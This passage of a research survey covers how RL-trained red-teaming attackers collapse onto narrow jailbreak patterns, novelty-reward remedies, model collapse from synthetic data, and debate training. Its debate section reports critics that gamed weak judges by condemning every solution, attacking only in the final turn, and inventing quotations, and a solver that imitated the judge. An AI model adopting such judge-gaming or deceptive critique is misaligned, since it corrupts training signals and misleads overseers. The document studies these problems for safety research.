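Length again accounted for part of the measured fall. Adjusted for length, retention at iteration 24 was 0.68 with the co-trained target, 0.57 with the frozen target and 0.84 at half the learning rate. A measure based on three-word sequences hardly changed, because attempts at the same behaviour shared few such sequences even when their embeddings were close.

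The remaining two explanations work together. Some attempts succeed more often than others, and the reward makes the attacker produce more of whatever succeeds. Successes clustered between iterations 2 and 12, when an attempt was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attempt of the previous iteration had succeeded. This advantage was nearly the same in all three versions, whether or not the target was updated.

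### Why narrow successes point to the reward

Successful attempts were also closer together than attempts in general. At every iteration of the three versions, the mean distance among successes was 0.70 to 0.93 times the mean distance among all valid attempts at the same behaviours. The same was true at all 72 updates of the earlier runs. Successes were already closer together at the first iteration, when the attempts came from the untrained attacker, so training cannot have created the difference.

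Because of this difference, the training rule pushes the attacker towards less variety. In Tava's runs, each GRPO group consists of the 16 attempts at one behaviour. If four of them succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the four successes more likely and the twelve failures less likely. Since the successes lie closer together than the failures, probability moves towards a smaller region, and the next 16 attempts are sampled from this narrower distribution. The reward does not counteract the narrowing, because a new kind of success gets the same +1.73 as a copy of a familiar one.

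With the co-trained target, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of training attempts in iterations 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% in the last four iterations. Late in training, attempts with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common opening. By the ratio formula for the optimum under a KL penalty, a ten-point gap at Tava's penalty weight of 0.005 would make the more successful of two otherwise equal patterns nearly half a billion times as likely as the other. The run was far from any such optimum, but even a modest difference in success evidently created strong pressure to drop approaches that worked half the time.

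All this evidence is correlational. Tava did not change the reward or measure whether particular attempts became more probable after an update rewarded them. In the three earlier runs, kinds of attempt that were overrepresented among successes showed little tendency to become more common in the next iteration (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.15). The correlations were higher in the new runs, at 0.30 to 0.65.

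Each version also ran only once. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings until the first target update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 by then. One classifier judged every attempt without a human check, so the lasting advantage of some attempts could reflect classifier bias rather than a weakness in the target. All the distances came from one embedding model. Tava planned the main iteration-12 comparisons in advance but added the iteration-24 comparisons after seeing the earlier results.

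### Does training the target keep attempts varied?

Many researchers expect co-training to prevent narrowing, because once the target learns to refuse an attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to look for another. Three studies offer some support. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that its co-trained attacker was 4.1% more diverse than the base model, measured by embedding similarity. In *AdvEvo-MARL* (2025), attack diversity fluctuated during co-training but ended higher. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a variety of targets. Attackers trained against fixed targets did better mainly against the one they had trained on and worse against others.

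Co-training also helped for a while in Tava's results. Retention with the co-trained target rose as high as 1.14 at iteration 7 and fell below 0.75 at iteration 16, six iterations later than with the frozen target. Slower learning does not fully explain the delay, because at checkpoints where 40–50% of attempts succeeded, average retention was 0.93 with the co-trained target and 0.68 with the frozen one. Once at least 70% succeeded, however, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51. With half the learning rate, by contrast, retention was 0.995 at iteration 12, when only 16% of attempts succeeded, but had fallen to 0.75 at success rates of 40–50%.

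The reported gains in diversity could therefore have been followed by a fall, since a measurement at Tava's seventh iteration would also have shown a gain. But the studies used different models, training methods and measures, so a fall wouldn't necessarily have followed. *Chasing Moving Targets* gives further evidence of novelty. Perplexity under the base model was 8.62 for the base model's own prompts and 20.00 for the trained attacker's. This shows that the attacker had moved away from the base model, but an attacker that repeated a single new pattern could score just as well.

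Tava's experiment is a weak test of how well co-training can work. Each target update took only about twelve optimizer steps. The target learned to prefer refusals on the examples it trained on, but between 57% and 65% of the attacker's training attempts still succeeded against it in the last four iterations. Because the attacker's dominant approach kept working, there was little pressure to move away from it. A stronger target, or several targets with different weaknesses as in *GPT-Red*, might delay narrowing much longer.

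Even if the target learned to refuse each new attack pattern, the attacker might only move from one narrow pattern to the next. Testers would then have a varied set of attacks only if they kept the attempts from throughout training, because the final attacker would produce just one narrow pattern. The final target could also no longer refuse patterns it had learned to refuse earlier in training.

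Training against a narrow attacker may leave a model vulnerable to other kinds of attack. When Bullwinkel and colleagues co-trained a target model with their larger attacker, the success rate of one standard set of harmful prompts fell from 23.7% to 1.7%, but the success rate of a collection of attacks that people had shared online fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that the lack of variety in the training attacks may explain the difference, though they did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

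### Rewarding novelty

If the success-only reward is the cause, the obvious remedy is to change the reward, as Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues had already done in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They argue that an attacker can stay random and still repeat itself. For example, an attacker that picks uniformly at random from five prompts has the same entropy on its thousandth attempt as on its first, even though it stopped finding anything new long before.

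Their method therefore remembers every prompt the attacker has written during training. To the usual reward for success, with its KL penalty and an entropy bonus, it adds

λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x),

where x is the new prompt and the weights λ set how much novelty counts. B₁ falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier ones, and B₂ falls as its embedding comes closer to theirs. Repeating a prompt makes it less novel, so the attacker has to move on to keep its reward.

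Hong and colleagues used a very small attacker model (137 million parameters) against several open models. When the target only had to continue a text, novelty rewards produced more varied prompts than ordinary reinforcement learning at a similar success rate. When the target followed instructions, novelty rewards also raised the success rate, perhaps because successful prompts were harder to find and exploration mattered more. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety much less than novelty rewards did, and no setting of the KL penalty alone matched them on both variety and success rate. An entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between the prompts' embeddings but did not reduce shared wording.

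These measurements cover every prompt the attacker writes during training, not just those it writes once trained. They suit a tester who wants the full log, but an attacker could score well by moving from one narrow pattern to another during training.

Novelty rewards also depend on the classifier that judges the replies. The method found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chat model to give replies the classifier labelled toxic, even though the model's developers had trained it heavily to avoid such replies. The four replies printed in the paper are confused, sometimes demeaning refusals of harmless questions, and the classifier gave one of them a 94% probability of being toxic. An attacker model rewarded for new successes will find new classifier mistakes as readily as new faults in the target, so a greater variety of successful prompts does not always mean more faults.

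### Choosing goals before writing attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) divides red-teaming into two stages. In the first, a language model generates many varied goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting existing human test prompts. This stage doesn't have to produce attacks that work, so it can aim for variety alone. Each goal gets its own yes-or-no question, which a judge later uses to check whether the target's answer fulfilled the goal.

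Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to pursue the goals it receives. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and can see its earlier ones. For the first, it earns more by staying close to a sample attempt written for that goal, which keeps attempts at different goals apart. For each later attempt, it earns

1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

If the bonus depends on similarity to the closest earlier attempt, rather than on average similarity, an exact copy earns no bonus. For example, if a new attempt duplicates one of ten earlier ones and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the other nine, its average similarity is only 0.28, but its highest is 1.

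Two attempts at the same goal will look similar because they share a subject, so Beutel and colleagues tried to remove the subject before comparing them. They computed the subspace spanned by the embeddings of the goals in a batch, subtracted each attempt's component in that subspace, and compared the remainders, which they treat as the attempts' style. They also penalised length, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding arbitrary text. The reward is the product of its parts, so an attempt that is original but fails still receives almost no reward.

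The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, with success measured by a general moderation classifier. Results for trained methods are averages of three runs. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
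| Varied goals, trained on single attempts | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Varied goals, rewarded for overall difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, rewarded for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Each addition recovered some variety but moderately lowered the success rate. The novelty reward's result averages runs that varied widely (the success rate had a spread of 42 points), and its prompts looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite the higher variety score.

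However, most of the attacks did not follow their assigned goals. When Beutel and colleagues counted only answers that fulfilled the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for the two rewarded for difference. Half of the success reward came from the general moderation score, and that half was easier to earn. Most of the variety in the table is therefore among attempts that did something other than what the tester asked for.

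In another task, the only test of success was the question specific to each goal. The trained attackers succeeded 32–42% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting without training, and kept nearly all of the overall diversity (0.20–0.21 against 0.23). Varied goals seem to preserve coverage only if the reward depends on meeting them. Rainbow Teaming, a population method, instead keeps an archive of attempts sorted by kind.

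### A diversity term that helped once and failed once

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker can learn to pursue goals absent from its training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a varied list of goals, each with its own scoring guide. On new goals, the version that did best in validation succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. Its successful attempts were slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

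They then added a diversity term with the same weight as the success reward. In one setting, the attacker's target was another copy of the same model and training lasted one pass through the data. With the term, success on familiar goals fell slightly, success on new goals rose, and the successful attempts became more varied than the untrained model's. In another setting, which had given the best results without the term, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded, even on familiar goals. That setting used a different target, a different judge and three passes through the data, and any of these differences could have caused the collapse. The researchers ran each setting once and lacked the computing power to try other weights, which might have prevented the collapse.

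The term's design may also limit its effect. It compares each new attempt with a fixed set written by the untrained model, whereas Hong and colleagues compare it with the attacker's own history. Because the fixed set never changes, an attacker could satisfy the term by finding one pattern far from that set and repeating it. The successful run did not end that way, but nothing in the reward would have prevented it.

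## Synthetic training data

Alignment teams use models to write data that would take people too long to write, including demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, pairs of answers for preference training and questions that test for unwanted behaviour. Some teams also generate documents describing how a model should behave and train on them like ordinary text. If the data has collapsed onto a few modes, the demonstrations teach a narrow habit and the test questions miss faults.

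### From prompt to training set

Suppose a developer wants 500 requests for medical advice to train a model to recognise when to send someone to a doctor. The developer writes a prompt, calls a generator many times, scores the results with a reward model and trains the model on those that score well.

The generator is usually an assistant that lost variety in post-training, so its requests are narrow from the first call. Each call also starts from a blank context, so the generator can't see its earlier requests and avoid repeating them. Even if the generator can produce every kind of request, a finite sample can miss the rare ones. In 500 draws, a category that makes up 1% of the generator's output has a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of never appearing, and one that makes up 0.1% has a 61% chance.

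The filter removes more of the unusual requests. Suppose they make up 5% of a large batch, scores are normally distributed, and the reward model scores unusual requests one standard deviation lower on average than common ones. If the developer keeps the top quarter, about 26% of the common requests survive but only 5% of the unusual ones, so the unusual share drops from 5% to 1%. If a model trained on the remaining requests writes the next batch, the losses carry over.

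### Repetition within one campaign

In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) asked GPT-5 mini for five items at a time, 200 times, with a fresh context each time. They then measured how many items from the last 50 batches were near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.85) of items from the first 50. The share was 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 4% for sustainable packaging ideas.

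The generator's distribution stays the same from the first call of such a campaign to the last, although Lingo and Chhajer describe the repetition as a progressive loss of diversity. Items repeat because the campaign has already used the likely ones.

Their remedy, Dynamic Context Evolution, has three parts. First, the generator estimates how likely another model would be to propose the same item, much as in Verbalized Sampling, and the system discards items with an estimate of 10% or more. Second, the system stores embeddings of all accepted items and rejects near-duplicates. Third, it rewrites the prompt before each batch. The new prompt lists the ten latest items and five from crowded areas as things to avoid, shows which categories have few items, and uses one of four rotating instructions, such as imagining a designer from another industry.

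Near-duplicates fell to zero in all three subjects, but the database guarantees this by rejecting every item that the measure would count. A second embedding model also detected none. However, in the packaging run without the remedy, it detected only 0.8% near-duplicates, compared with 4% for the first model, so the size of the original problem is uncertain too.

The number of clusters of related ideas is more informative. After 200 batches of packaging ideas, the full method produced 18, 18 and 17 clusters in three runs, compared with 2, 14 and 17 for plain prompting. In single runs, the database alone gave 9 clusters, the rewritten prompts alone 17, and the two together 19, which suggests that most of the increase came from the rewritten prompts. These counts depend on the clustering settings, and when Lingo and Chhajer allowed clusters of only three ideas, plain prompting produced more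 clusters.

Filtering by the generator's own estimates is riskier. The 10% threshold would have removed 852 of 1,000 ideas from plain prompting, including 826 that were predictable but not near-duplicates of anything. A training set also needs ordinary cases, and a developer who filtered medical requests this way might lose the most common complaints.

Removing duplicates strictly can also leave too little data. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, the exam questions yielded only 54 training examples. A classifier trained on them reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 12.7%. Loosening the threshold to 0.90 yielded 164 examples and raised the score to 44.9%. For packaging ideas, the same change lowered the score from 30.5% to 14.2%, partly because the accepted ideas were spread over more categories.

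### Filtering by reward, round after round

Many image generators offer four pictures for each request. Users pick one, and the picks can end up in later training sets. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where this leads. In their model, a user sees K samples and picks one with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The next model trains only on the picks. When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(R(y)) and rescales, so after t rounds

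p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(t R(y)).

This is the optimum under a KL penalty with β = 1/t and the starting model as the reference. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C, ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1 and a hundred to β = 0.01, by which point B has almost vanished. The developer never chose a β, and the implied penalty weakens with every round. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions. A small K slows this, because no output can become more than K times as likely in one round.

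In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues retrained a generator on pictures from ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, using a classifier's confidence in its predicted class as the reward. The reward was not designed to favour any class, but the class shares became steadily more unequal, probably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A quality filter can therefore narrow a dataset in ways its designers did not intend.

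Mixing real data into the training set limits mode collapse. If a fixed fraction of every training set is real and the model reproduces its training set accurately, each mode keeps at least that fraction of its real share. With two-thirds real data, a class with a real share of 10% cannot fall below 6.7%. When Ferbach and colleagues used this mixture in a further run, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

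Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added users whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them. When users initially preferred airplanes and the model trained only on the pictures they picked, airplanes rose from about 10% of its output to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate when users initially preferred them. With 90% real data, the shares stayed close to equal in both cases.

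In another run, Wei and colleagues wanted four classes to keep a share of at least 8% each. A mixture with half real data, spread evenly over ten classes, guarantees each class only 5%, and the four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. The researchers then chose real data that favoured those four classes. All four stayed above 8% with only a third of the data real. This mixture cost about a third less than an even one with 80% real data, which also met the target. The method protects only classes that its users specify.

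*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that adding a limited amount of real data failed to defend a model against deliberately misleading choices of samples.

### Model collapse without a filter

Variety can also disappear over generations without any selection. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) consider an ideal model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Each generation trains on a finite sample from the one before, so a category missing from one sample can't appear in later ones.

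Suppose each generation draws 500 items. The category with a 1% share has a 0.7% chance of being lost in the first generation and about a 42% chance of being lost by the tenth. For the category with a 0.1% share, the chance rises from 61% to about 92%. Eventually only one category remains, and each category's chance of being the one left equals its original share. This is the same process as the genetic drift described earlier, with model generations in place of training updates.

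Real models add errors of their own, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may not find the best fit. To test this, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. The later versions predicted real text less well, but the decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data. The generated text drifted towards sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, though it also included some that the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with a form of beam search that favours likely sequences, which may explain part of the drift.

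### The accumulation reply

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't delete their old data after each generation. They trained series of small language models on children's stories, either replacing the previous data with new synthetic stories each time or adding the new stories to it. Prediction error rose when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it. The larger dataset explained only part of this difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they replaced the data with a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one.

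In a simple linear model, error stays bounded when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data, because generation i adds error in proportion to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If each generation trains on a growing but purely synthetic dataset, the added error is proportional to 1/i, and that sum grows without limit.

A model can lose variety even when its error stays bounded. In the same study, an image model trained on accumulating pictures of faces still generated faces of different genders, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories. The stories are also weak evidence about human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" ones.

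*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement over whether it occurs. One image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Researchers who defined collapse as any increase in error said the model had collapsed, while those who defined it as unlimited growth in error said it had not. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that synthetic data is unlikely to ruin future models, but expect some rare content to disappear.

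They also calculate that, in the ideal sampling model, the number of generations before only one category remains is proportional to the number of training items. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. This is much less reassuring for alignment datasets, which may have only hundreds or thousands of items. Rare categories also disappear long before only one remains, as in the example with 500 draws.

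Filtering further weakens the argument that accumulating data prevents collapse. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that the variance of normally distributed data shrinks to zero if each generation keeps only samples near a fixed target, even when all earlier data stay in the pool. Each generation adds as many items as there were real ones at the start, so the real share after t generations is only 1/(t + 1). A filter pushes every generation in the same direction, while unfiltered samples differ from the pool in random directions.

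This collapse is slow because each new generation is a smaller share of the growing pool. After t generations, the variance has fallen roughly as t^(−ψ), where ψ depends on how strict the filter is. If ψ is 0.5, the variance halves each time the number of generations quadruples.

Qiao and colleagues consider institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic data only against data from their own patients. They simulated this by giving filters a small, unrepresentative set of real images for comparison, and kept one candidate in four. After ten rounds on a ten-class image dataset, random selection covered more of the real variety than any of three standard filters (a recall of 0.48, against 0.35 to 0.47). On two other datasets, the filters did as well as random selection or better. Combining reference data from ten parties, without exchanging the images, raised recall on the ten-class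 dataset to 0.57 or 0.58. The pool contained no real images, so these tests were harsher than the setting in the proof.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can avoid collapse and still leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. But a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source, according to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). When a developer trains one student model on data from a fixed teacher, the student misses whatever the teacher lacks, but the loss doesn't compound.

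Recent work therefore focuses more on which content models lose, and how soon, than on whether they will collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists poor performance on rare cases among the early signs of collapse. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from one generation to estimate the risk of later losing a rare mode in a setting where each generation gets a fixed quota of fresh real data.

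### One source model or several

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had models answer about 15,000 questions that already had human-written answers. They then fine-tuned the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on answers from one Llama model, four models by different developers, or people.

The table shows the outputs' average perplexity under the original Llama, as a measure of how far they had spread. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. The 8B model was trained on answers from small models, and the 70B figures here are for training on answers from the largest models.

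| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One source model | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Four source models | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on synthetic data from one source narrowed the outputs slightly. Training on data from four sources broadened them, but the increase was only 6% as large as the increase from human data for the smaller model and 18% as large for the larger one. Text can become less predictable by getting worse, but at least some of this gain was real, because models trained on four sources also predicted unseen human answers better than models trained on one. Variety of meaning changed less than variety of wording.

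The results for safety were mixed. Schaffelder and Gatt combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and looked for answers that a Llama model rated as both harmful and well written. No human checked the ratings. When the source models were small, training on a single one appeared especially risky. For the 70B model, the risk from using several sources grew with the size of those sources. They suggest that training on answers from several large models may give a model conflicting rules about what to refuse, but they did not test this. Training on human answers also weakened the safeguards, though the harmful answers the model then gave tended to be of lower quality.

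Source variety also affected how models judged text. Before fine-tuning, the 8B model preferred its own summaries of news articles to others by 0.258, on a scale where 0 means no preference. This preference fell to 0.193 after training on one source, 0.159 after four and −0.013 after human data. The 70B model strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones, by 0.620 before fine-tuning and 0.498 after training on human answers. If developers use such a model to filter a mixed dataset, it may remove much of the human text they added for variety.

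Schaffelder and Gatt don't attribute the effects only to how varied the source models' answers were, because the four models also differed in style and in which requests they refused.

### What each remedy keeps varied

An attribute grid sets the mix of examples in advance. For the medical requests, a developer might list ten complaints, five kinds of patient and four levels of urgency, then ask for the same number of requests in each of the 200 combinations. Another approach assigns each model call a persona, such as a retired bus driver who distrusts hospitals. The table compares these with the other remedies.

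| Remedy | What it keeps varied | What it can leave uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute grid | The listed attributes | Everything unlisted, such as the phrasing and reasoning within a cell |
| Personas | Topics, vocabulary and circumstances | The generator's style and its stock idea of each persona |
| Memory of earlier items | Whatever the embeddings can tell apart | Differences the embeddings miss, and items the generator never proposes |
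| Several teachers | Habits that differ between teachers | Habits that the teachers share |
| Human data | Rare cases and wording that models seldom produce | Gaps in who contributed |

A grid addresses the sampling problem most directly, because it gives even a category with a natural share of 0.1% its own quota. The quotas hold only if the filter ranks items within each cell, because ranking the whole batch together can empty cells whose items the filter scores too low. Someone also has to check that items match their cells, since Beutel and colleagues found that red-teaming attacks often did not match their assigned goals when the reward did not depend on those goals.

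Categories are less reliable when the generator invents them. In the packaging run, the generator used 707 labels for about 950 ideas, so most labels applied to only one idea. A category with a single idea may be a real gap or just another name for a category that already has many ideas.

Personas only work if the model can still take another point of view on request, and Dierking and colleagues showed that training can damage this ability. If the same generator writes the list of personas, the list may have the same gaps as its other output.

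Using several teachers helps more when their outputs differ. Two teachers generated the reasoning data that may have narrowed Olmo 3, and adding a third with similar outputs might have changed little. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied fine-tuning data alone can fix sameness that comes from the base model.

Human data had the largest effect in Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls its continued use the standard protection against model collapse. It is also the most expensive remedy. When the budget covers only a small amount, Wei and colleagues' results support spending it on the categories that the generator underrepresents rather than on a representative sample.

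## Debate between models

Researchers use the word "debate" for two practices. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the first in 2018, as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Proponents hope that the debaters will break a hard question down into claims small enough for the judge to check, and that true claims will be easier to defend than false ones.

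In the second practice, several models, usually copies of one model, answer a question separately. They then read one another's answers and reasoning and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote gives the final answer. Papers usually call this "multi-agent debate", but "discussion" describes it better, because the models don't have to disagree or convince a judge.

Results about discussions between agents don't automatically apply to debates with assigned positions, or vice versa. Agents in a discussion can change their answers, but debaters can't, so convergence in discussions isn't evidence that debaters will converge. Likewise, a benefit that comes from a judge checking arguments may not appear when the speakers vote instead.

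### What forced opposition guarantees

Assigning debaters opposite positions guarantees that the judge sees two answers, but the arguments for them may still converge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and required each to keep to a broader view that fitted its assigned answer. They feared that without this rule, debaters trained to be truthful might exploit ambiguous wording and express the same view in different words. They did not test how often this would happen.

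Forced opposition also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the decisive flaw. Suppose step 7 of a ten-step proof is wrong. The opposing debater must argue against the proof, but it can do so by complaining that step 3 lacks a justification. The judge may dismiss the complaint as minor and accept the proof. If the judge instead rejects the proof because of step 3, the verdict is right but training rewards the wrong criticism.

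The risk is greater when both debaters come from one model, because they may share its blind spots. Suppose a model overlooks 30% of errors. If it overlooks them at random, five independent critiques will all miss a given error only 0.24% of the time. If it always overlooks the same 30%, all five will miss those errors every time, and further rounds of debate won't help. Errors the model made itself may often be among those it always overlooks, since it might have avoided an error it could recognise.

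Even a debater without blind spots can fail to expose a flaw. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest debater hides the flaw in a claim that is easy to make but extremely hard to refute.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) shows that a critic can be useful even when it is the same model that proposed the solution. One model proposed solutions to programming and logic problems and also critiqued them, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. The critic was free to agree with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points. The share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic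 made no difference in the other two pairings.

The critic helped when it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule, and the pairings that benefited were also the most capable. The same-model critics caught some errors the judge would otherwise have missed, so they did not share all of the proposer's blind spots.

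In all five pairings, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters. The discussion under the online post *When does debate help a weak judge* raises the possibility that a critic misses the same errors as a judge from its own family. The researchers said they would test critics from other families.

### Training debaters against a judge

The best-known early results on debate between language models come from Khan and colleagues (2024), who let debaters read a text that the judge could not see. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive by optimising their outputs during the debate, without changing the models' weights, so the study can't show whether training narrows arguments. According to Elasky and colleagues,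 the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the gain came from debaters supplying missing evidence.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained language models to debate, with each model arguing for an assigned answer to a reading-comprehension question, and found that this training improved judges' accuracy (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). In more recent studies, researchers train one model to solve problems and to criticise its own solutions.

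In principle, this training could narrow arguments just as reward optimization narrows other outputs. If a stern complaint that could apply to any solution wins slightly more of the judge's votes than a critique that names the real error, training favours the complaint.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language. In debates with two critic turns, it learned to agree first, then attack the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

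The solver's accuracy still rose, and ended between the accuracies of a solver trained without a critic and one trained on the true answers. The researchers attribute the critic's behaviour to the game's rules, which rewarded the critic only when the judge rejected the solution and gave the critic the last word. The published curves come from a single random seed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where RLAIF means reinforcement learning from an AI judge's feedback. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model as both solver and critic, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each debate. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remainder. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the true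 answers. The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with the critic.

By the end of training, the critic relied on two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, which rarely won a majority of the votes. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It developed the same habits whether it was prompted to be honest or to make the best case against the solution.

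The clearest figure for narrowing in this study comes from the solver trained without a critic, which learned to add text imitating the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training, and in almost all of them later. The solver trained with a critic did not develop this trick, so an opponent can also prevent one kind of collapse.

This success depended on limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When the judge was too weak to solve the problems itself, even a word-limited critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

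Two other studies are harder to interpret. Guan and Hou trained a 1-billion-parameter model in a more elaborate form of debate. They report that its strategies either exploited the opponent's weaknesses or became uninformative, but a model that small may fail for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, used best-of-n sampling instead of training. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising both sides was no better than optimising the solver against a fixed critic.

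In contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in early experiments that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. The methods may explain the difference, because best-of-n can only select critiques that the model already produces, while training can make new ones common. The two teams also used different tasks.

No known study measures argument diversity during debate training. Wells et al. and Kenton et al. describe the critics' strategies from reading transcripts, which can reveal a dominant habit but not how many other arguments have disappeared. Outside debate training, *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by human writers and language models on the same public question, reporting the share of main arguments that occur only once. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026) compares the words that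 agents use in discussions, so it would count a reworded argument as a new one.

A useful test for collapse in trained critics would be to sample many critiques of the same flawed solution before and after training, count the different objections, and check whether the decisive one is among them. A low count is not always a sign of collapse, because a good critic should name the same error every time if a proof has only one.

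The judge's reliability matters because its verdicts are the training signal. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Model judges benefited much less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These debaters had no training in debate, so they had not learned what persuades a particular judge.

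### Agreement after discussion

Discussion reduces variety more directly, because agents can adopt one another's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the resulting agreement comes from reading other agents' messages. Three copies of a model answered a question separately and then discussed it for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the copies revised their answers equally often but saw only their own earlier responses. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for questions with known, non-numeric answers.

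| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussion, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

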